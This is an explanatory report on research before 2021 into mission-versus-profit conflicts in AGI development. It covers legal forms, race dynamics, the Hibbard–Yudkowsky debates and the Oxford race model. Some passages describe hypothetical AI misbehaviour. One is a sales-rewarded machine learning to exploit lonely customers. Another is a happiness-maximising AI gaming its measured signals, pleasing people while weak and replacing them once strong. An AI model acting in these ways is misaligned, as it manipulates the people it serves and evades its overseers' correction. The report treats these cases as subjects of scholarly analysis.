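# Research on mission and profit in AGI development before 2021

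## What the conflict was and who studied it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people do. Between about 2000 and 2020, a small community of researchers argued over who ought to build it. They expected that AGI could bring enormous gains, but many also thought that a badly made system could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including people who had no part in making it and no share in the profits. They therefore asked whether anyone should trust an organisation that answers to investors to build it. The mission-profit conflict is the tension between an organisation's stated public purpose and the returns its owners or investors expect.

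OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company. Its founders wrote that they could concentrate on benefiting humanity because they were "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that they meant to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars and that, to raise the money, it had set up a company that could pay returns to investors (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed both announcements, so new people taking over cannot explain the change.

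Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, used a definition of AGI close to the one above to decide which projects to count. They contrasted AGI with narrow AI such as Deep Blue, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but do hardly anything else. Under this definition, an AGI could be general without being very intelligent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, defined AGI more strictly, as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The difference matters because a general but weak system would neither make its owners extremely rich nor pose much of a threat. When people in this debate talked about extinction or unprecedented profits, they meant either the stronger kind of AGI, or superintelligence, which is AI that significantly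 exceeds human intelligence.

Everitt and colleagues found little agreement on whether or when AGI would arrive. They argued that its dangers were still worth studying, just as a city may sensibly pay for earthquake-proof buildings even when an earthquake is fairly unlikely.

In this report, an AGI lab is any organisation whose stated aim is to build AGI, whatever its legal form. It can be a university group, a charity or a division of a listed company. Stated aims are a weak test because, as Fitzgerald and colleagues warned, a project's real goals may differ from its published ones. They noted that few of the corporate projects they studied named profit as a goal, even though profit often motivates such projects.

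AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how AI is developed and used. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for the field, distinguishes it from AI safety, which studies how to build the system. Governance research studies the institutions around the people who build and use it. The agenda lists what those people need, including the right goals and incentives and a suitable "organizational home". The mission-profit conflict is largely a dispute about that last item. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe 2019), a set of slides, defines "governance" in both a descriptive sense (the processes by which people make and carry out decisions) and a normative one (a good set of such processes). Every AGI lab has governance in the descriptive sense, but people disagreed about whether any lab had it in the normative sense.

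### Three legal forms

The legal forms differ in whom the directors answer to and who may receive the surplus. The details here follow American law because OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware. As an example of a surplus, an organisation might have $10 million left at the end of the year after paying wages and bills.

If the organization is a charitable nonprofit, none of its net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual, meaning someone with a personal interest in its activities, according to *Inurement/private benefit*, a guidance page from the IRS, the US tax authority. It can pay reasonable salaries and spend the $10 million on its purpose. Its directors have no shareholders to please and must serve that purpose. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) explained that state attorneys general are the main officials who check that they do.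 The safeguard therefore depends on a few public officials and on the character of the board. Ellen Aprill, a law scholar at UCLA, told Axios that even with the right rules "it comes down to the board doing its duty", and that money is very enticing.

In an ordinary company the directors can pay the $10 million to the stockholders or reinvest it on their behalf. The judge in a recent Delaware case, Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, restated their duty: they must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. So the directors of an AGI company could pay for a year of safety testing if they thought an accident would ruin the firm. They could not pay for it purely for the sake of strangers. (In practice "long-term" leaves a good deal of room,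 since a director can usually find some story in which caution pays.)

A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, and its $10 million may likewise end up with the stockholders. But its directors have a different duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate.

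That duty is limited. The directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be $2 billion of stock in a company worth $100 billion. In a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The directors are protected if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. They must report on the public benefit at least every two years, but only to the stockholders.

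Cook's case gives some idea of how much freedom this leaves. A committee of directors at MPower, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, approved an emergency financing that would cut the other stockholders' holding from 74.5% of the company to 15%. Investors with nearly 30% of the stock sued, and Cook dismissed the claim because they had not alleged enough to overcome the statute's protection for directors. The investors sued to protect their money, so the case doesn't test what happens to a board that neglects its mission. But as the statute is worded, the same protection would cover a board that leaned towards profit, provided that the board was informed and had no stake in the outcome. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, objected that the directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty by default to put a charitable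 mission above all else.

Founders can also combine the forms by having a nonprofit control a company, as at Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex. The law scholars Eldar and Orberg define control as actively managing the company through decisive influence over its operations, typically by holding most of the votes or having the power to appoint the board. OpenAI adopted a version of this structure in 2019 and capped investors' returns. How much control is enough remains in dispute. Jill Horwitz, also at UCLA, told Axios she doubted that a nonprofit that only appoints people and decides whether to go public could ensure that the company puts the nonprofit's purpose first.

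### Four worries

People who objected to profit in AGI development often had different concerns. Some feared that developers would cut safety measures to beat competitors. Others feared that developers would keep the gains for themselves, gain power over governments and research, or drift from their original mission. The distinction matters because a legal form that addresses one of these concerns may do nothing about the others.

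The worry about safety has the most theory behind it, and much of that theory rests on two ideas from economics, externalities and limited liability. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no say in the decision that caused it. If a tannery owner saves $10,000 a year by dumping waste into a river, and a fishing village downstream loses $50,000 of its catch, the owner keeps dumping even though the two together are $40,000 worse off. Dafoe described the catastrophic risks of AI as negative externalities that are unusually hard to address, because the harm may be extreme and hard to predict and will cross borders and generations. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because someone who buys $1 million of shares in an AGI company can lose at most that million, however much damage the company does, but could gain many times more.

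In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two trawler owners share a bay. If both limit their catch, each earns $100,000 a year. If only one overfishes, that owner earns $120,000 and the other earns $60,000. If both overfish, each earns $80,000. Each owner earns more by overfishing whatever the other does ($120,000 against $100,000, or $80,000 against $60,000), so both overfish, and each earns $20,000 less than if both had held back. Unlike the tannery's owner, who gains from the dumping, the trawler owners lose by their own reasonable choices, and both would welcome a rule that bound them.

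Fitzgerald and colleagues also described a race to the bottom in AGI development: the projects as a group would do better if each kept a high safety standard, but each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Everitt and colleagues reported a more specific version of this problem. Building specialised AI tools might be safer than building a general agent that plans towards goals, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern worried that the incentive to give the tools more general abilities would be too strong. Everitt and colleagues thought this incentive would be especially hard to resist if several organisations were competing.

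This argument applies even without a profit motive. Investors may add to the pressure, but two charities or two governments could race just as hard if each believed that the other would ruin the world. If the race is the main danger, turning one company into a nonprofit does not change much, and the remedy has to bind all the racers at once.

Keeping the gains is a separate problem because it would arise even if the AGI worked perfectly. Dafoe thought that AI services cost a lot to develop and little to supply, and that a better service attracts customers, whose data then improve it further. If so, a few firms could capture most of the value. He also argued that as machines took over more work, a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital, who are already fewer and richer than the people who live by wages. Legal form does matter here, because the ban on private distribution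 stops a charity from enriching its founders. An ordinary company, by contrast, exists to make its stockholders richer, and a public benefit corporation can do so too.

Large firms might also use their position to influence the people who are supposed to restrain them. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that big corporations tend to concentrate global wealth and bias government policy in their own favour. He wanted AGI developers to publish their code openly instead. Bostrom objected that open code would put every project on the same footing and so make the race closer, which means that a remedy for concentrated power could make the safety problem worse. Dafoe's list of places that did AI safety work in 2018 included DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, alongside university centres and an independent institute. Some of the people best placed to judge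 whether a lab should slow down were therefore employed by one. This is evidence that they depended on the labs, but it doesn't by itself show that their conclusions were biased.

Drift from a founding mission is the hardest of these to catch, because no single decision has to look like a betrayal. Dafoe called the general process "value erosion from competition". An actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what it must do to keep up, and keeping up brings the power and wealth it needs to keep competing. Axios described how this happens in an AGI lab with a commercial arm. Managers can always argue that they need more revenue to pay for engineers and computing, because humanity gains nothing if a purely commercial rival comes to dominate. This argument is a problem because it may be true on any given occasion. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI promised that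 its mission would come first, and in the same passage reserved the right to update its structure "as the world changes". A reader could see that as ordinary prudence or as a loophole, and a mission as broad as benefiting all of humanity gives outsiders little to measure a change against.

### The period and the people

Large investment in AGI development did not arrive on a single date, so this research cannot be defined as the work that preceded it. Google bought DeepMind, a London AGI company, in 2014, and Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. In 2015, OpenAI's backers committed $1 billion as donations, not investments. Someone writing in 2016 could already observe one AGI lab inside a listed company and another funded by donations. The research has no clear starting date either. The earliest work that Fitzgerald and colleagues cited on the danger of a race dates from 2000.

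The end of 2020 is still a reasonable place to stop. As late as March 2019, OpenAI employed around 100 people and described its work as developing technologies, "not commercial products". Up to then, and for a while after, most of what researchers wrote about profit forecast how labs would behave once they had a lot of money and something to sell. Later writers had cases to observe. By October 2025, Delaware's attorney general had completed a "long and intensive negotiation" with OpenAI over its governance (Delaware News, 2025). There are also two smaller reasons for the cutoff. Fitzgerald and colleagues collected most of their data between June and September 2020, so it shows the field near the end of the period. And GovAI, the research group that Dafoe founded, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit.

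Four groups took part. AGI researchers such as Goertzel and Marcus Hutter had their own society, journal and conference series. The existential-risk institutes, which study threats to humanity's survival, included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Dafoe and his colleagues at GovAI were policy scholars. Critics of corporate AI, among them the AI Now Institute in New York, wrote mainly about systems that companies and governments already used. The boundaries were loose, at least between AGI developers and the risk institutes. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) lists Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI, as a participant in a workshop on coordination, alongside researchers from all four risk institutes.

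## First arguments about who should build AGI, 2000 to 2009

The first of these arguments to reach a wide audience was that nobody should build AGI. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made it in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He expected computers to reach human-level power by about 2030. He put intelligent robots in the same class as engineered organisms and nanotechnology (machines on the scale of molecules) because all three might copy themselves and get out of control. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a machine that copies itself can keep doing damage. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

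Joy's complaint about profit was more specific than a dislike of business. In the twentieth century, governments had mostly developed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in their own laboratories. Companies were developing the new technologies, under pressure from competitors and with nothing to gain from publicising the dangers. This also made a ban hard to check. An inspector who wants to know whether a robotics firm has crossed a forbidden line may have to read the code that the firm hides from its rivals. Joy hoped that new protections for intellectual property would persuade firms to accept this, but he didn't work out what those protections would be. In a footnote he took up a point by David Forrest, who had written about regulating nanotechnology. If the law made developers pay for all the harm they caused, none of them could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so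 in theory none should start. (In practice, limited liability lets a company start anyway.)

Joy's best precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. James Hughes, a public policy scholar at Trinity College in Hartford, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he pointed out that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. He added that a ban would also stop research needed for defence and give up cures and cleaner industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, also rejected relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

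Hughes and most of the other people in this section thought the dangers were real. If somebody was going to build AGI anyway, these people had to say who should build it.

### Whose values the machine would have

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to solve the problem of "friendly" AI before anyone built a powerful system. A friendly AI would act for the good of humanity and keep doing so as it became more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, set out the theory in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). He expected any regulations from Congress to be unworkable. He put more trust in talent, because he thought "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", who were most likely to solve the problem.

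Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought this was naive. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, granted that individual researchers would make the breakthroughs and that many of them would mean well, but he expected their ideas to end up with wealthy organisations. Researchers might publish their ideas, sell them or produce them as employees, or a government might seize them, as had happened with some cryptography research in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful machines to run on $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks, and the owners of the expensive computers would decide what the machines learned to pursue. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. He argued that only a strong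 public movement, working through government regulation, could force the owners to protect everybody else.

Hibbard expected these machines to learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earned them a reward. He thought the dangerous ones would be those that formed close personal relations with huge numbers of people. For example, a machine that talked with 100 million customers every day and was rewarded for sales would learn which of them were lonely and what they would buy to keep the conversation going. This would not require a malfunction, since the machine would be doing what its owner had paid for.

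Hibbard also criticized the Institute's design guidelines for relying on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. The guidelines defined friendliness in a way that only an already superintelligent machine could work out, and left programmers to choose the values that would guide the machine until it became superintelligent. Hibbard saw this as a loophole that would let a company interpret the vague words to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines.

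The next day, Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied to Hibbard that the danger was somebody destroying the world by accident, since few people want to do it on purpose. He thought that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it a fair set that represented the whole species. The hard part was knowing how to do it at all, and he wrote that people who argued over which values to put in were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". A corporation that tried to build a machine to pursue profit would lose control of it rather than rule the world, and so would everyone else who tried without understanding the problem.

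He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He thought that people with enough computing power might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it, but that nobody could make it friendly that way. On this view, a rich and careless organisation is a threat whatever its goals. He also admitted that the Institute's theory was incomplete, which conceded much of Hibbard's point about vague words.

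Yudkowsky said very little about nonprofits. When Hibbard predicted that wealthy organisations would buy up the breakthroughs, Yudkowsky answered, "SIAI is a nonprofit, and I am not for sale at any price." He said these were his own choices, which were all he controlled. His answer was more a promise about his own character than an argument about legal form. Nonprofit status doesn't stop a researcher from leaving, or a competitor from reading what the charity publishes.

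Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard showed whether legal form or technical design matters more. If any builder has a one-in-ten chance of making a machine that does what the builder intends, replacing a company with a charity can improve the result in at most one case in ten, because in the other nine the machine does something nobody intended. If the chance is nine in ten, the choice of builder could matter in nine cases out of ten. Yudkowsky argued as if the chance were about one in ten, and Hibbard as if it were about nine in ten. Neither had evidence for these odds, and in 2003 there was no AGI to test them on.

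Even if Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty, his argument doesn't show that a builder who could give the machine fair values would do so. He answered that a person capable of learning the art would not use it for something so "small and mean", and that such a person would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma (the two-party version of a collective action problem) and so would find a way to cooperate. But the trawler owners in the earlier example can understand their situation and still overfish, because understanding the problem doesn't change what each of them earns. Hibbard warned in his answer of 11 May 2003 that machines with profit as their goal might enrich their owners at everyone else's expense. But his argument about owners' values holds only if the owners are fairly good at instilling those values, and he insisted in the same answer that he had never called safe AI easy.

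Ben Goertzel, who joined the discussion, thought that the main disagreement was about speed. In a "hard takeoff", one AI improves itself so quickly that nobody outside the project has time to react, and everything depends on whether its designers got it right. In a "soft takeoff", machines improve gradually, and the public can argue, inspect and legislate along the way. Yudkowsky said that he worried only about the first kind. If powerful organisations owned programs with major social effects but no capacity for rapid self-improvement, he might treat that as "ordinary politics". Hibbard's message of 26 May 2003 predicted that the first intelligent machines were probably decades away and that years or decades more would pass before the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence shoots far beyond the human level. So each of them was roughly right about the world he expected. (Goertzel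 himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he didn't find very reassuring.)

The best argument against relying on a nonprofit, made later, was that even one with perfect motives could lose the race, or win it and have its machine taken away. By 2004 the Institute had a new plan, in which a powerful program would first predict what humanity would collectively want and use the result to guide a superintelligence. If the prediction gave no reliable answer, the program would decline to create superintelligent minds. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, asked how this would stop anybody else from creating them. He found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did win, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they carried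 on or published. His example was George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was treated this way.

### What a regulator would enforce

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to people who wanted regulation was to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said nobody had ever managed it. Hibbard took up the challenge in a reply on 29 May 2003, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

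His rule applied to any machine that could learn and could perform more than a set number of operations per second. He guessed that the limit should be 10^15, about 25 times the speed of the supercomputer centre he gave as an example. Such a machine could have only one initial goal, human happiness, which it would measure from people's faces, voices and body language. The rule would usually not cover ordinary programs that needed more power, such as weather forecasting programs, because they don't learn, and others could apply for an exemption.

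He offered two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build these machines. Since few factories can make advanced chips, the government could require manufacturers to build in a mechanism that shut the chips down when someone linked too many of them together without a certificate. The police could also recruit informers, because ambitious projects employ many people, and some of them fall out. Under the looser one, private projects could get licences, but government inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove they had complied.

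Yudkowsky objected to the goal Hibbard had proposed. Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003 quotes him as arguing that a machine built to pursue happy faces and voices could meet that goal with a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work well at first, because while it was weak it could not replace people and would have to please them. By the time it was strong enough to replace them, nobody could stop it. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness went with family life, food, freedom and friends. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In 2006 Hibbard was still arguing that a superintelligence would not mistake tiny smiley faces for people, although he had by then moved beyond his original proposal.

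Yudkowsky made the stronger argument. Hibbard explained why the machine would be able to tell a happy person from a doll, but not why that difference would affect its goals, since his rule rewarded it for the signs of happiness. The case also suggests that good motives are not enough. Hibbard had nothing to sell and sincerely wanted to protect the public, yet his rule would have required every powerful AI to have a goal that may well have been disastrous. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to the part of the rule that prescribes a goal, and doesn't affect the case for inspectors or limits on computing power.

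Hibbard's reliance on government is also awkward because he had said that governments would build machines to pursue political and military power, yet his strict option would give one government a monopoly on them. He answered that the public would have to control that government through a movement like those for consumer protection and the environment. Yudkowsky didn't believe this, because he thought Congress couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard had no patience with what he saw as the Institute's contempt for ordinary voters, and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Institute.

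Hughes also wanted regulation, but thought a national regulator would be too weak. He proposed international agencies that could inspect laboratories and call on penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He saw codes of ethics and professional self-regulation only as stopgaps. He acknowledged that international regulation would be difficult. In the arms control treaties of the early 1990s, neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere", and companies were just as reluctant to reveal their secrets. Even existing international bodies were open to influence. Critics of the Codex Alimentarius, which sets voluntary food standards, complained that it consulted corporate spokesmen far more than public health advocates.

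Hughes and Hibbard disagreed about how regulators could find dangerous AI, which any regulation would depend on. Hibbard thought AI would first appear in huge computer centres, which inspectors could find by their size. Hughes thought the idea of a "facility" made no sense for AI research, so governments would have to watch for dangerous AI across the whole global network, perhaps through the groups that already fought computer viruses. That would be much closer to mass surveillance than keeping a list of large buildings, and would do far more harm to privacy and freedom.

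Hughes also argued that companies would spend too little on safety even if nobody was racing them, because few customers will pay in advance to prevent a hypothetical catastrophe, so a firm can't easily make money from it. His example was Bioshield, a multibillion-dollar American programme begun in 2004 to interest drug companies in treatments for biological weapons. The companies stayed away because governments would be the main buyers and the profits looked too small. He therefore wanted a special tax on firms that profit from dangerous technologies, to pay for research into safe design and defences. Such a tax works whether or not a firm has good intentions, and it doesn't require the firm to change its legal form.

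Regulation later became more acceptable at the Institute. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) listed it among the most promising medium-term responses. Kaj Sotala was working at MIRI at the time.

### Rivalry, and what AGI researchers thought in 2009

Joy had called an arms race in the new technologies perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such a race is hard to end once it begins. Carl Shulman applied this concern to AGI in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), four years before the first formal model of such a race. He argued that competition for economic and military dominance would erode caution. Suppose a project is three months ahead of its nearest rival and needs four more months to finish its safety tests. It can wait if coming second means some lost sales, but skipping the last month or two of tests starts to look reasonable if a rival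 company would own most of the economy or a rival state could dictate terms.

This changes the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, because politics could matter even in a hard takeoff, where everything was supposed to depend on the designers' skill. If one project could pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks, the prize for finishing first would be enormous, and the designers would have less time to use that skill. The builder's situation can therefore change the odds of an accident, even when the builder has no wish to misuse the machine. Hibbard had come close to saying this when he warned that well-meaning institutions "may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". The argument still rested on incentives and the history of weapons, with no example from AGI to support it.

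*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference in Washington for researchers trying to build AGI. Respondents were asked to imagine that the first AGI able to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company focused on profit. They estimated the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity in each case.

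The answers varied widely. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an earlier summary of the results, reported that four of the 21 researchers put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The other 17 thought the builder made some difference, but they disagreed about which builder was more dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it, which is roughly the division between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. The survey does not support the claim that companies are worse than the military or an open-source project.

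These numbers are weak evidence because there were only 21 respondents, so each counts for almost 5% of the total. Eleven were academics, six of them still PhD students, and only two worked as researchers at major corporations. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) noted that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. That optimism could push their answers about danger either way, since someone who expects AGI soon may have thought harder about the risks or may simply like the project. Some respondents also asked which version of the Turing test the question meant. A machine that can chat for an hour might be quite harmless, so two people with the same fears about superintelligence could give very different answers if they had different versions in mind. The answer choices also left out an ordinary nonprofit that keeps its code private,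 and any builder under the kind of regulation that Hibbard and Hughes wanted. A vote for "open source" was a vote for publishing code, which either a company or a nonprofit can do.

When the survey asked how an extra $100 billion a year would change their forecasts, most of the same people expected little benefit (AI Impacts found that the dates moved by only a few years, although a typo gave some respondents a figure of $1 billion). Several thought so much money would slow the work, because researchers would turn to administration and getting rich. Many believed progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were sincere because the respondents stood to gain from more funding. If the respondents were right, a small nonprofit had a real chance of building AGI first, but it had almost none if the work required Hibbard's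 $5 billion computers. OpenAI gave much the same reason, the cost of computing, when it turned to investors in 2019.

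## The Oxford race model and the common good principle, 2013 to 2014

Carl Shulman argued in 2009 that rivalry would wear away caution, but he put no numbers on the argument. Four years later he helped to supply some. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford issued it as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. (Shulman contributed during his time as a research fellow at MIRI.)

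The model assumes that the first AI will be very powerful, and that a disaster becomes more likely as its builders take fewer precautions. It doesn't specify the precautions, but calculates how many a team would take if it wanted to win and knew that its rivals did too.

### How the race works

Each team has a capability c, its ability to build AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes every precaution scores −0.1 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 that takes half of the precautions and scores 0.

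The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the winner in this example has an even chance of causing a disaster, regardless of the loser's greater caution.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's safe success compared with its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The paper gives every team the same e and leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

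Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. The easiest case to follow is the one in which everybody knows everybody's capability. Suppose the strongest team leads the second by a gap D (Δ in the paper). If the leader chooses a safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − D. Its expected payoff from doing so is just under s − D, because success is worth 1 and disaster is worth nothing. If it stands aside, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets (1 − e)s on average. So it stands aside when

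s − D ≤ (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = min(1, D/e). (The paper states this result without writing out the inequality.)

If the gap is 0.2, enmity is 1, and both teams begin with total safety, the second team cuts its safety level to 0.79 and takes the lead. The leader cuts to 0.98 and gets the lead back, the second team cuts to 0.77, and so on until the second team has no precautions left. By then the leader's safety level is down to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80%.

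With the same technology and gap but an enmity of 0.5, the teams stop cutting precautions earlier, when the leader is at 0.4. The second team could then win by dropping to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, and standing aside is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance of a disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.2 and nothing else changes, the second team gains nothing by undercutting even a leader that takes every precaution, so there is no disaster.

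At an enmity of 0.5, this is a collective action problem like the one facing the two trawler owners. If both teams kept to total safety, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the second team 0.5 instead of 0.2, so both should welcome a binding rule. But at an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or destroys the world, so it has no reason to sign a safety agreement. High enmity therefore makes the race more dangerous and harder to stop by agreement.

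### Rivals and secrets

Because nobody knows in advance how large the gap will be, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and averages the risk over all possible draws. A team gains one point of score by dropping every precaution, so µ shows how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 5, the best team will usually win even if it is careful. If µ is close to 0, skill hardly matters, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

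The paper compares three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. In the first case, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by x times its 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety.

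With µ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. The one exception is elsewhere in the model, where extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to have the highest capability when there are more teams.

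The paper's abstract emphasizes that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but the body qualifies this finding. Teams are safest when they know neither, because a weak team that doesn't know it is weak has no special reason to take extra risks. However, full openness can be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and skill doesn't matter much, as the third row of the table shows.

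Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the real position of AI research in 2013. They reasoned that organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

Their practical suggestions partly conflict. They thought that groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Where enmity was high or skill mattered a lot, they also suggested that teams might keep their capabilities secret, though they admitted that secrecy can get in the way of trust. In their model, two teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about capabilities face a 50% risk. If they share all information about their capabilities and this lowers enmity to 0.5, the risk falls to 42%. If enmity falls only to 0.8, the risk rises to 59%.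 Sharing code could also narrow the gap between the teams, which was Bostrom's objection to Goertzel's open projects.

### Where profit comes in

The model has no variable for profit, and its equations are the same whether the teams are companies, charities or armies. The word "profitable" appears once in the paper, to describe a project that succeeds. Commercial stakes affect the model only if one interprets them as raising e, the enmity between teams.

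Suppose, using invented figures, that a team values a safe AI at 10 whoever builds it, because it will enjoy the cures and cheap goods like everyone else, and expects another 90 in profit if it is the builder. A rival's success is then worth a tenth of its own, so e is 0.9. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 78%. If the shared benefits were worth 90 and the private profit only 10, e would be 0.1 and the leader would take every precaution. On this view, the part of the prize that only the winner gets raises the danger, and the Windfall Clause of 2020 would have shrunk that part by sharing out extreme profits.

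On the same reading, two charities can race as hard as two companies, because a charity that distrusts its rival has a high e even if it expects no profit. A company could have a low e if its investors also owned large stakes in its competitors. The model supports the claim that profit makes builders careless only if profit is a large part of why they mind losing, and it provides no evidence on whether that is so.

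The model also includes only the harm a disaster does to the racing teams. If most of the victims are outside the race, as Dafoe's description of AI risk as an externality implies, a safety level that suits every team could still be too low for everyone else.

### What the model leaves out

There may not be a single winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether getting there first would let anyone completely dominate the losers. They write about states, and they point out that a country has much less reason to fear defeat if it can still catch up afterwards, which would lower e in the Oxford model. Their larger objection is to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They think racing adds so much risk of catastrophe for the racers themselves that it is in nobody's interest, and that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

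Even if this argument is right, a race to the bottom remains a danger, because people may race even if it is a mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that an American attempt to get to AGI first could lower safety standards, although they don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

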